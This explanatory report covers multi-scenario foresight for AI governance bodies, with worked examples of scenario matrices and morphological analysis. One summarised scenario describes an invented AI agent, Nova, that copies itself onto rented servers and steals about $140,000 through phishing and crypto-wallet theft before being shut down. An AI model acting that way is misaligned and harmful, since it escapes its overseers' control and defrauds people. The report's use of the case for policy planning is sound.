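# Multi-Scenario Foresight for AI Governance Bodies

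## What is a multi-scenario exercise, and why would an AI governance body run one?

In a multi-scenario exercise, an organisation writes several contrasting accounts of how the future could unfold and then examines its plans against each. Military strategists developed the method after the Second World War, and oil companies and city governments later adopted it. More recently, AI governance bodies have begun using it too. These are the ministries, regulators, AI safety or security institutes and international organisations that make or advise on rules for AI.

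AI governance bodies have to write rules today that will work in a future nobody can yet describe with much confidence. Suppose a ministry requires a person to approve every consequential decision that an AI system makes. If AI progress has slowed by the time the rule takes effect, the requirement is easy to meet, because people still do most of the work and can check the rest. If progress has accelerated, the systems may make decisions faster than any staff could read them, in fields where the reviewer has less expertise than the system, and approval becomes a formality. Official scenarios cover both possibilities. In the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly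 wealthy countries, ranges from a complete stall to acceleration. An official who drafts for only one of these possibilities is assuming it will happen, quite possibly without noticing.

### Scenarios, forecasts and single stories

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, written to explore that future rather than predict it. Planners have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what the word means. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) tested that complaint by collecting 77 definitions from the planning literature and counting the words in them. The definitions repeatedly described a scenario as a possible, internally consistent story about the future and the outside forces that shape it, and as part of a set whose members differ in some way that matters. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared meaning, and the sample leaned towards one school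 of planners, but the description fits the AI documents well.

The Government Office for Science left every UK policy intervention out of its scenarios so that departments could insert their own policies and see what changed. What counts as an outside force depends on who is planning, though. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on risks from AI, notes that one actor may be able to change a feature of the world that another cannot. For example, a small national regulator has to take international safety standards as given, while a large government may help negotiate them.

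A scenario is plausible when people judge, on current knowledge, that it could happen. A plausible scenario can still be quite improbable, but it should give the reader a believable chain of causes.

A scenario set is a small group of contrasting scenarios developed together from the same critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose direction is unknown. The UK's Government Office for Science uses six: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far nations cooperate. An important factor doesn't qualify if its direction is predictable. The office expects AI capabilities to keep rising in all its futures, so only the pace of that rise is a critical uncertainty. The UK and OECD sets are both unweighted, meaning that the scenarios have no assigned probabilities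 or order of likelihood, a choice that planners dispute.

A forecast, by contrast, attaches a probability to an event defined well enough to check. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answer gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Readers can check such forecasts against events, and can check shorter-range ones sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* includes a comparison of earlier predictions for 2025 with what happened. The median forecaster was about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue growth. Nobody can score an unweighted scenario this way. If AI progress stalls, the people who wrote the acceleration scenario were not wrong, because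 they never predicted acceleration, but readers also have no track record by which to judge them.

A third approach is to write a single detailed story. The best-known example in AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), also from the AI Futures Project. It narrates the rise of superhuman AI at a fictional company. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", but both rest on roughly the same premises about how fast AI improves. An agency that tested its plans against both would still not know how those plans would fare if progress were slow.

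Planning around one story also ties the plan to that story's dates, and in this case the dates moved a good deal. At publication, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In November 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus complained, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that the United States had built its national policy around an idea without sound analysis behind it. The next month the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same project, then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the whole team now expected AI able to replace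 human AI researchers outright at some point in 2027, unless there was a deliberate slowdown.

These dates refer to different milestones, so they don't form a single series, and forecasters ought to revise when evidence arrives. Marcus's confidence that the danger had receded now looks misplaced. The worry about basing policy on one scenario has held up better. A ministry that had set its legislative timetable by *AI 2027* would have relaxed in the winter of 2025 and scrambled the following autumn.

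### From RAND to Shell

The method began with Herman Kahn, who worked from 1948 to 1961 at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military. He wrote hypothetical sequences of events about how a war might start and escalate. According to an account that Spaniol and Rowland relay, the humorist Leo Rosten borrowed the name "scenario" from the film industry, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised creating a story more than forecasting.

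Pierre Wack then made the practice famous in business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, between 1971 and 1982. He wanted scenarios to lead managers to question their picture of reality and change it where necessary. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* recounts that Wack, on retiring, said these mental maps were among the hardest things to change. For Wack, then, the scenario document was a means of changing how managers thought.

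Practitioners later disagreed about which futures to study. Crawford describes three main approaches. Intuitive logics, which descends from Shell, works with plausible futures. *La prospective*, a French school founded by Gaston Berger, starts from preferred futures. Probabilistic modified trends works with probable futures, in which analysts extend past trends and estimate how particular events would change them. The British and OECD exercises on AI mainly use intuitive logics, with some borrowing from the other approaches. Hobbs and colleagues, for instance, extrapolated trends in AI performance to make their scenarios more concrete, but declined to say which scenario was more likely.

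### Why AI invites the method

Planners use scenarios under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the full list of outcomes. Scenarios are justified if officials must act before the data settle these questions. The Government Office for Science, which distinguishes deep uncertainty from risk, goes further and holds that more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That seems too strong, given that the office rewrote its own evidence base after three years of new data.

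AI fits the description. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted were highly uncertain about the rate of AI progress to 2030 and had little confidence in their ability to predict it. The OECD team, using information up to October 2025, judged the evidence too thin to discount any of its four classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD offers these four as a baseline for analysing later developments.

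Past surveys show how much expert opinion can change. Grace and colleagues compared the dates by which AI researchers gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys. Forecasts have also moved later. For *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)*, 49 researchers who had answered the question in 2016 answered it again in 2019, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076.

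The wording of the question affected the forecasts about as much as the year it was asked. In 2023, researchers who named the year in which the odds of machines outdoing people at all tasks would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the date moved back to 2116.

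These numbers are now too old to plan on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), says that by early 2026 prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. It also found that surveys, markets and models had all moved towards earlier dates, and took this as a real signal. Experts therefore had reason to expect advanced AI sooner than they once had, but they still could not produce a date that held for long.

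Convergence Analysis gives two reasons to doubt that better forecasting would close the gap. First, forecasters usually begin from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and there are no similar events to count for the arrival of AI more capable than people. Second, skilled generalist forecasters and subject experts debated the risk of human extinction from AI in a long tournament, and their views had not converged after months of argument, even though they had incentives to persuade one another.

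The disagreement persists even when everyone reads the same evidence, and a regulator is in no position to settle it. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the developer Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues drew on that estimate for their 2027 forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely confirmed METR's findings but reached the opposite view. Tadepalli argues that the estimate concerns the automation of AI research and does not show whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else, since data from other fields may be slow to collect. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also objects that records of actual use inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks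 than the benchmarks behind the influential forecasts suggest. Sarma and colleagues describe a general pattern in which people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, reach very different conclusions.

A regulator might write scenarios because the alternative, averaging expert forecasts and planning for the middle, may prepare it for a future that no expert expects. A plan for moderate progress can fail whether AI progress stalls or takes off. Sarma and colleagues compare this to how defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They add that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a given action would change that chance. Convergence Analysis treats scenarios and forecasts as complements, with scenarios helping to identify which questions are worth forecasting. It also concedes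 that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. Choosing a strategy then requires judging which scenarios are likelier, so an exercise that starts without probabilities may need them at the end.

Governance bodies also have more ordinary motives. The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to serve as a shared baseline, so that departments planning for jobs, defence or health at least start from the same futures. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, offers four scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, an aim similar to Wack's. Sometimes the purpose is to bring people together. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank hosted in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Think tanks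 also write scenarios for governments to use. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written at the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios to inform policy decisions under deep uncertainty.

### The process in outline

Participants in an exercise widen the range of futures they consider (the creative phase), then narrow it and check what remains (the analytic phase). Planners then use the finished set. For its first set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science drew on more than 70 experts, chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote these up as narratives. Departments have since used them to stress-test policies by checking how each policy would perform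 in every scenario. Real projects alternate between the creative and analytic phases. Hobbs and colleagues settled on four scenarios, then added eight variants, including one in which AI excels at digital work but remains poor at physical tasks. When the British team updated its set for 2026, it returned to its list of uncertainties, separated the effect on jobs from the extent of adoption after reviewers' comments, and worked forward again from six uncertainties.

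## How do participants imagine futures they do not expect?

People mostly imagine the future by extending the present. An official who expects AI to improve steadily, in the hands of the same few companies, tends to write scenarios that differ only slightly from that expectation. In the creative phase, facilitators work against this by breaking the task into small steps, so that participants build much of an unfamiliar future before anyone asks whether they believe in it.

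Scenario planning usually follows a sequence from Intuitive Logics, an approach derived from Shell's scenario work. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence in eight stages. A hypothetical national AI regulator can serve as an example.

### From a question to four futures

The first stage is to fix the focal question and the time horizon. Suppose the regulator wants to know what powers and staff it will need to inspect the most capable AI systems in 2032. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, advise planners to start from the "ghost scenario", the future that an organisation's current plans already take for granted. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews with senior managers revealed 15 such assumptions. Fazer's earlier what-if questions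 had been about the company itself, such as a double-digit fall in sales volume, and had not broadened anyone's thinking. Questions about the outside world, such as whether a key raw material might change, worked better. The regulator's ghost scenario might be that AI improves at a steady rate and that a few foreign companies continue to build the best systems and let inspectors in.

Scenarios should usually look further ahead than the plan they inform. Unum, a British insurer in the same study, was writing a strategy for 2030 and set its scenarios in 2040, which encouraged broader thinking. AI planners rarely look that far ahead. The Government Office for Science ends its narratives at 2030 and adds a short outlook to 2040, but warns that outcomes become much more uncertain.

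Participants next list the driving forces that affect the question. They find many of these by horizon scanning, a search for early signs of change. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016) presents scanning as a way to include important factors for which nobody has good numbers. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* gives a common checklist of political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental forces, which makes a group of engineers less likely to list only technical ones. The regulator's list might include chip supply, training data, investment, the share of AI research that AI performs, the cost of the largest training runs, the theft of trained models, and the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Early signs of change can alter a set of scenarios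 quite late in the process. When Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open-weight models, the Centre for Future Generations gave one scenario an additional ending, in which AI development is spread across more countries.

In the third stage, participants group the forces by cause and effect. They draw each group as a diagram of arrows leading to one outcome, without deciding which way that outcome will go. In the regulator's first diagram, chips, data and investment determine how fast AI improves, and better AI then speeds up the research that improves it. In the second, training costs, staff moves, theft and open-weight releases determine the size of the leading developer's advantage. Drawing the arrows shows which forces are causes or consequences of others. The Centre's team left job losses out of its core list because they depend largely on how autonomous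 AI becomes. It also left out a shortage of training data because that matters mainly through its effect on automated AI research.

The fourth stage sets two extreme outcomes for each group. The regulator could borrow the Centre's definition of automated AI research for the fast end of the first axis, where AI agents can speed up the entire research and development process at least threefold. That threshold dates from a project that closed in April 2025. METR estimates that Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace, which makes a threefold speedup look less extreme, and a regulator starting now might choose a higher threshold.

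The other axis needs an equally careful definition. The Centre defines a clear front-runner as one developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. The Government Office for Science puts a monopoly of "a few companies and countries" at the concentrated end of its scale. Five evenly matched companies would therefore count as concentrated on the British scale, even though none would meet the Centre's definition of a front-runner. The regulator here uses the Centre's definition.

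Participants then rank the groups by uncertainty and impact and keep the top two, which become the axes of a two-by-two matrix. They add short descriptions to each quadrant, then expand these into narratives. Short versions of the regulator's four narratives might read as follows.

| | One developer at least a year ahead | Several developers within months of each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | In 2028 one company hands most of its research to its own AI. It gains more from using its best models than from selling them and stops releasing them. By 2032 inspectors know only what the company chooses to show. | Staff moves and theft spread each advance within months, and no developer will pause for long tests. By the time a six-month inspection ends, the developer has replaced the system. |
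| **Gradual progress** | Training costs drive rivals out. Hospitals and tax offices come to rely on one supplier, which answers an unwelcome ruling by threatening to leave the country. | Cheap open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones, and thousands of firms modify them. Inspecting developers achieves little, because most harm comes from later users. |

None of the four scenarios is the ghost scenario, and each calls for something different: access rights, speed, bargaining power, or supervision of users. The matrix also makes participants explain combinations they would otherwise have skipped. For example, it is hard to explain how several developers could stay level while progress is fast, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research should pull ahead. In the narrative, theft and staff moving between companies can explain why it does not.

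A two-axis matrix is simple, but it leaves out every other factor. The British team, with six uncertainties, and the Centre, with nine core parameters, instead used morphological analysis, which handles many factors at once. The Centre still introduces its finished scenarios through the same two variables as the regulator's matrix.

### Does the word "plausible" free the imagination?

The matrix covers only the range between the extremes that participants choose in the fourth stage. The standard instruction is to choose the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible, and the Government Office for Science also wanted ends that were "plausible but extreme". Advocates of Intuitive Logics argue that asking for plausible outcomes frees people's thinking, because probabilities tie them to past frequencies. Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that people judge plausibility much as they judge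 probability, by checking an idea against what they already know.

They tested this in September 2021 on 264 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All were native English speakers with a degree or equivalent, and each received £3 for about 20 minutes' work. After a short training session, participants studied diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths in England and behind UK house prices. They saw the figures for August 2021 (2,989 deaths and a median price of £264,244), and then versions of each diagram that led to a high and a low outcome. Everyone saw a simple diagram for one topic and a complex one for the other. Each participant then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022. Depending on the group, the instructions asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values. The average answers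 are given below.

| Wording | Diagram | Deaths, high | Deaths, low | House price, high | House price, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Simple | 6,654 | 1,531 | £298,930 | £232,517 |
| Probable | Complex | 6,625 | 1,453 | £315,986 | £230,608 |
| Plausible | Simple | 5,693 | 1,661 | £315,797 | £215,673 |
| Plausible | Complex | 12,012 | 1,274 | £310,740 | £227,883 |
| Surprising | Simple | 41,095 | 1,138 | £365,776 | £191,525 |
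| Surprising | Complex | 12,610 | 2,490 | £403,449 | £190,830 |

Participants who looked for surprising house prices put the high price 38% to 53% above the current one, compared with 18% to 20% for those who looked for plausible prices and 13% to 20% for those who looked for probable ones. The surprising group's range from low to high was about twice as wide as the plausible group's.

The pandemic result is less reliable. The average of 41,095 deaths has a standard deviation of 124,013, so a few very large answers probably account for much of the average. With the complex diagram, the plausible range was slightly wider than the surprising one. Across both diagrams, the surprising range was significantly wider (p = 0.030), but only on a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

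The "plausible" and "probable" ranges barely differed. For deaths, the difference was not significant. For house prices, the plausible range was a little wider on a one-sided test (p = 0.039), though the high estimates alone did not differ significantly. The sample was chosen to be large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so "plausible" may widen ranges slightly without the study detecting it. In a closing questionnaire on what the words mean, participants in the "surprising" group did not distinguish the probable from the plausible, while the other two groups did so at least partly.

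All this weakens the claim that giving up probabilities is enough to free the imagination. A team that asks for extreme but plausible outcomes may get roughly the same range as if it had asked for probable ones, while believing it has gone further. As a remedy, Derbyshire and colleagues propose asking for surprising outcomes in the fourth stage, which takes no extra work. The team can still check later whether it can explain how those outcomes would come about.

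However, the experiment measured only how far apart the estimates were, not whether they were useful. A wider range is not necessarily better, since a participant can type a large number with no idea what would cause it. The complexity of the diagram made no significant difference to the ranges, which leaves some doubt about how closely participants were reasoning from the causes it showed.

The house-price study also differs considerably from a foresight exercise on AI. Its participants were not experts, and they worked alone online on diagrams that somebody else had drawn. In a real exercise, specialists argue for days, and the group may moderate extreme suggestions or make them more extreme. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that a full test would need several hundred knowledgeable people in matched teams. AI experts would also rarely have an official monthly figure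 to start from, because many of the outcomes, such as whether a system stays under human control, have no agreed unit. They would also disagree about what is surprising. A researcher who expects AI to replace AI researchers in 2027 would be surprised by a stall, while a sceptic would be surprised if the replacement happened. If everyone in a group shared one view, the word "surprising" might widen their range of outcomes in only one direction.

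Some facilitators rely less on wording and give participants a future to explain. Unum's team wrote pairs of cards with opposing outcomes, such as AI creating high-skilled jobs and AI displacing workers widely, and groups had to map a sequence of events leading to the outcomes on their cards. *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes a workshop at Georgetown University in which participants worked from one of four paths for society to 2049, which were growth, collapse, continuation and transformation. They placed AI developments along the path and wrote policies to match. Participants who have to explain a collapse cannot default to continuation. These designs seem sensible, but the evidence for them comes from the people who ran them, without comparison groups.

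### Who is in the room?

If surprise depends on what people already believe, the choice of participants matters at least as much as the instructions. The Centre for Future Generations brought together 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry to keep commercial interests out. It sought people who knew about Chinese AI governance, US national security and biological risks, and asked them specialist questions. By contrast, the roughly 70 experts who contributed to the first British set of scenarios included some from industry, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

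Each choice has a drawback. Companies may use stronger systems internally than they release, and the Centre kept out most of the people who have worked with those systems. The British office included them, but its experts developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the office concedes that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives. The Centre took much longer and lost some key experts who could not fit several rounds of feedback into their schedules.

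The Centre's outside experts also came in fairly late. Its staff drew up the initial list of 25 factors and eliminated combinations before the experts commented on drafts. Those comments did change the set of scenarios. The staff had assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in acute conflict. The experts suggested that rival powers might instead settle into long, measured hostility, and the Centre wrote both endings.

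Another problem is that the best-known AI scenario sets come partly from one circle of people. The names on the list include Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, three people from CIGI, two with ties to Convergence Analysis, and Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD's paper. The Centre's staff also met regularly with other scenario writers to criticise each other's work. These exchanges probably catch errors, but a future that appears in several of the sets has less independent support than it seems to, and one that is missing from all of them may never have occurred to anyone in that circle.

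### Writing the narratives

Once participants have a combination of outcomes, someone has to turn it into a story. The Centre drafted its scenarios year by year, reasoning that a single year's developments in AI can change the strategic position. The drafters also explained why a scenario lacked certain things, such as powerful open-weight models.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives several scenarios the same opening, until a distinctive event separates them. In its Plateau scenario, high-quality training data runs short through 2026, investors lose enthusiasm and progress flattens. At the start of 2027 FrontierAI, an invented company that leads the field, stakes its strategy on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending the run brings only modest gains. AI shares fall, start-ups fold, and by 2029 AI has become a cheap and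 ordinary tool. In the other the run succeeds, and four months later a rival, OmniAI, releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good. In December 2027 outsiders strip out its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

Invented companies and dated events make readers follow how one event leads to another. A regulator can see that a decision to publish a model helped bring about the second ending, and can consider what it would have done that month. The turning points need not be catastrophes. In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, before the company and the US authorities shut it down. The incident brings governments to a summit even though the sum is trivial.

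A shared opening also limits what the endings can test. Both versions of Plateau assume the data shortage and the investment slump, so neither shows how a policy would fare without them. Making the split depend on one training run may also suggest that single events decide the future more often than they do. Derbyshire and colleagues cite the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who observed that people use the plausibility of the scenarios that come to mind as a clue to how likely an event is. A detailed, well-told story may therefore raise a reader's estimate of its probability, even in a set that is meant to be unweighted.

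The Centre added graphs to help readers compare the scenarios. It starts by assuming that the computing power used for the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, with growth slowing over time in both. The staff derived such figures partly from the stories, so the graphs illustrate the scenarios but are not evidence for them.

Each British narrative instead describes the world of 2030 under six headings, one per critical uncertainty, with scores from 1 to 5. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but for different reasons. Computing power, data and the design of current systems limit progress in Slow Burn, while geopolitical conflict slows it in Open Frontier by disrupting supply chains. This format makes it easy for a department to look up its own subject, but is less helpful to an official who wants to know when the two futures would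 begin to look different.

### Drafting with language models

The Centre took eight months to get from its first combinations to finished scenarios, and such delays are one reason teams have turned to language models. OECD OPSI's *Instant scenarios* describes OECD staff trying them on scenarios for public bodies in December 2023, and calls the technique experimental and unproven. By late 2025 it was common. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), produced with the OECD, surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. According to the OECD, most already used AI for tasks such as scanning and supporting scenario development. They valued it mainly for saving time, and many worried about invented facts and dependence on existing knowledge. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports that only 12% named idea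 generation and creativity as a benefit.

The time savings look real, though they were measured roughly. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that using AI to produce narratives and videos took 50% less time at Fazer and 40% less at Unum. These figures cover the final products, not the workshops, and two of the four authors work at those companies. Fazer had outside experts check the drafts, and Unum's staff checked theirs against the original documents. Some prompts were designed to produce disagreement. Unum had a model argue for and against each assumption in its ghost scenario, which fits the purpose of the creative phase better than polishing prose does.

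It is less clear whether the drafts widen anyone's view. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues ran a workshop on recycling with ten managers from a Swedish municipal company. Two groups each picked one direction for every trend on a list, and a facilitator entered the choices into ChatGPT 3.5. The resulting scenarios were similar in style and needed revision, though the groups had also chosen several of the same trends. One scenario presented as positive a trend that some managers had considered negative, and this misunderstanding led to a useful argument. The six people who answered a later survey tended to feel some ownership of the scenarios. But they had been listening to a presentation while ChatGPT generated the text, and there was no comparison group, so AI may have contributed little to that feeling.

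Similar drafts are a particular problem in scenario planning because the scenarios in a set are supposed to contrast. *Computational KJ-Ho* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which generative AI raised the novelty of individual work by 8.1% but made the works more alike. A planner may therefore find one AI-written scenario fresh but several of them repetitive.

Most quality ratings do not detect this problem. *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) reports that two of its authors judged 30 of 34 generated scenarios valid, but "valid" meant that the text depicted the impacts named in the prompt. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), 45 workers rated 450 short AI-written accounts of workplace risks at 3.70 out of 5 for usefulness. A second language model gave broadly similar usefulness scores but diverged most from the workers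 on novelty, so a team would be unwise to let a model decide which of its scenarios are surprising. Much of this evidence comes from models well behind those of late 2026. Newer models may write more varied scenarios, but these studies cannot show whether they do.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that automates the search for futures without a language model. The program takes a starting situation and a list of possible events, then works out every distinct outcome reachable within a set number of events. It does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so familiar futures get no priority. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, it produced eight narratives. They put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that did go to war by the start of 2026. A similar run on shipping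 produced the Suez Canal blockage of 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. The researchers already knew what had happened when they published these tests. The program can combine only the kinds of event that an analyst has already described to it, so somebody still has to think of the unexpected ones.

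## How are hundreds of combinations reduced to a few coherent scenarios?

When a team has too many uncertain factors for a two-by-two matrix, it can use morphological analysis. The team gives each factor a few possible values, lists every combination, and removes those whose values contradict each other. It then picks a handful of the remaining combinations and writes them up as narratives.

With n factors of two values each, there are 2^n combinations, or 32 for five factors, 512 for nine and more than 33 million for 25. Teams check pairs of values instead of reading through every combination. Any two factors have four pairs of values between them, and n factors form n(n−1)/2 pairs of factors, so there are 2n(n−1) checks, or 144 for nine factors. Ruling out a pair removes every combination that contains it, which is a quarter of the original list.

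Checking pairs of values saves work only when there are many combinations. Five factors with two values each need 40 checks but have only 32 combinations, so a team might as well read all 32. The savings grow when factors have more values. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) describes seven factors with six values each, which produce 279,936 combinations. A team could screen them with 756 checks.

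A team may rule out a pair of values because they contradict each other by definition, because they are very unlikely to occur together in practice, or because the team has decided not to consider them. Ritchey accepts all three grounds but warns teams to be careful with exclusions based on their own preferences and to label them clearly.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI regulator from the previous section keeps its two factors, the pace of progress and the size of the leading developer's advantage. It adds two more: whether rivals' open-weight models are within months of the best system, and whether governments have signed a treaty limiting AI development. Four factors with two possible values each give 16 combinations.

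The regulator rules out two pairs. The first is contradictory, because one developer cannot be a year ahead if rivals' open-weight models are only months behind. The regulator rules out the second because it judges that governments would not sign a costly treaty while progress was gradual. Each pair appears in four combinations. Because the pairs share no factor, exactly one combination contains both, so the regulator removes 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. Nine remain, one for each cell of this table.

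| | One developer a year ahead, open-weight models far behind | Several developers close together, open-weight models far behind | Several developers close together, open-weight models nearly level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress, treaty** | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| **Fast progress, no treaty** | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| **Gradual progress, no treaty** | Keep | Drop | Keep |

The regulator can choose the scenarios that differ most by counting the factors on which each pair differs. Any two of the five cells marked "Keep" differ on at least two factors, so none is a near-copy of another. But the most varied set is not always the most useful. This one leaves out the future in which one company races ahead with no treaty to restrain it, which may be the one that worries the regulator most.

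The treaty rule is also weaker than it looked, because a treaty that limits AI development could be the reason progress is gradual. The check tests only whether two values can coexist, not which one causes the other, so the regulator should have kept the pairing of a treaty with gradual progress. Restoring it would bring back three combinations and raise the total to 12.

Grading the pairs makes doubtful cases like this easier to find again. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what signs of future human technology might be visible from afar, scored the consistency of each pair from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The researchers kept pairs that scored 2 or 3, which left three scenarios for the world's economy, politics and society. A language model supplied arguments about the pairs, but people made the decisions. A team that keeps such scores can later lower the threshold and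 see which combinations return.

### How the British set went from 32 to five

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) explains how it built its first set in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It grouped 27 narrower uncertainties into five broad ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It gave each of the five only two extreme outcomes. The office admits this was "an unrealistically binary simplification", but it needed to simplify to reach a manageable number.

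The team tested each outcome against every other to reduce 32 combinations to 13, and the experts then voted on the final five. The first cut may have required few decisions, because ruling out four pairs of outcomes can be enough to leave 13 combinations. This happens, for example, if the five factors are placed in a row and no two neighbours can both take their higher value.

Much of the reduction had happened earlier, when the team grouped the uncertainties. The "higher use" outcome combines widespread use of AI with positive public sentiment, while "lower use" combines limited use with negative sentiment. No combination of extremes therefore includes a public that relies heavily on AI and resents it. The "controlled access" outcome similarly combines ownership by large technology companies with high computing requirements. Combinations that separated these paired features were not on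 the list, so they could not be chosen in the vote. The team restored some of the lost detail when it wrote the narratives, and one scenario includes a strong public backlash.

The vote also left access and safety linked in the final set. GO-Science scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on the five uncertainties. The three scenarios with tightly controlled access score 4 or 5 for safety, and the two with open access score 1 or 2. A department that tested a policy against this set therefore could not tell whether a bad result came from open access or from poor safety. Global cooperation never scores above 3, so the set is also of little use for testing a plan that depends on close cooperation.

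The 2026 update fixed some of these problems. Its six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, allow 15,625 different profiles in principle, or 64 if a team uses only the extremes. The Government Office for Science says it followed the same method as before, but its methodology chapter describes a revision of the earlier set and reports no new count of combinations or second vote. Of the five scenarios, only Augmented Growth is new. The other four each have a clear predecessor, and one of them also absorbed themes from another old scenario.

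The revised set only partly breaks the old link between access and safety. It now includes a scenario with concentrated control and unsafe systems, Take-Off, which scores 2 for access and 1 for security. It still has no scenario that combines wide access with safe systems, because the only one with a 5 for access scores 2 for security. The scores are approximate. Slow Burn, for example, gets a 3 for access in its narrative but a 2 in the annex that compares the old and new sets.

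### How the Centre went from 25 factors to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, preferring those that were largely independent of one another. It treated each factor as something that either happens or does not. Keeping all 25 would have produced about 65,000 times as many combinations, so this choice narrowed the field far more than any later check. Some of the rejected factors still appear in the narratives. For example, the Centre left out a Chinese move against Taiwan because it thought the move mattered mainly through its effects on chip supply and rivalry, yet the ending called Hot War includes an invasion of Taiwan.

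The Centre then looked at pairs and triplets of values among the remaining nine factors. It spells out four exclusions.

| Combination removed | The Centre's reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no method for aligning highly capable AI | Alignment matters less if AI does not become highly capable |
| A clear front-runner and a "narrow US lead", without an international agreement | Both cannot be true while companies lead AI development |
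| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy |
| An escalating US–China race without automated AI research | AI would probably not become such a high security priority |

These rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations when applied exactly as the Centre coded them. They remove 59%, almost exactly the share the British team removed at the same stage. Ritchey reports that consistency checks typically remove 90% or even 99%. Because their checks removed less, both AI teams had to do much of their selecting afterwards, by judgment.

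The Centre grouped similar combinations into about ten archetypes, a number it thought readers could manage. For each group, if changing one factor would not alter what the scenario meant for policy, the staff merged that variation into another scenario. They acknowledge losing some nuance this way. Expert feedback changed the archetypes further, and Özcan and colleagues eventually published five scenarios with two endings each.

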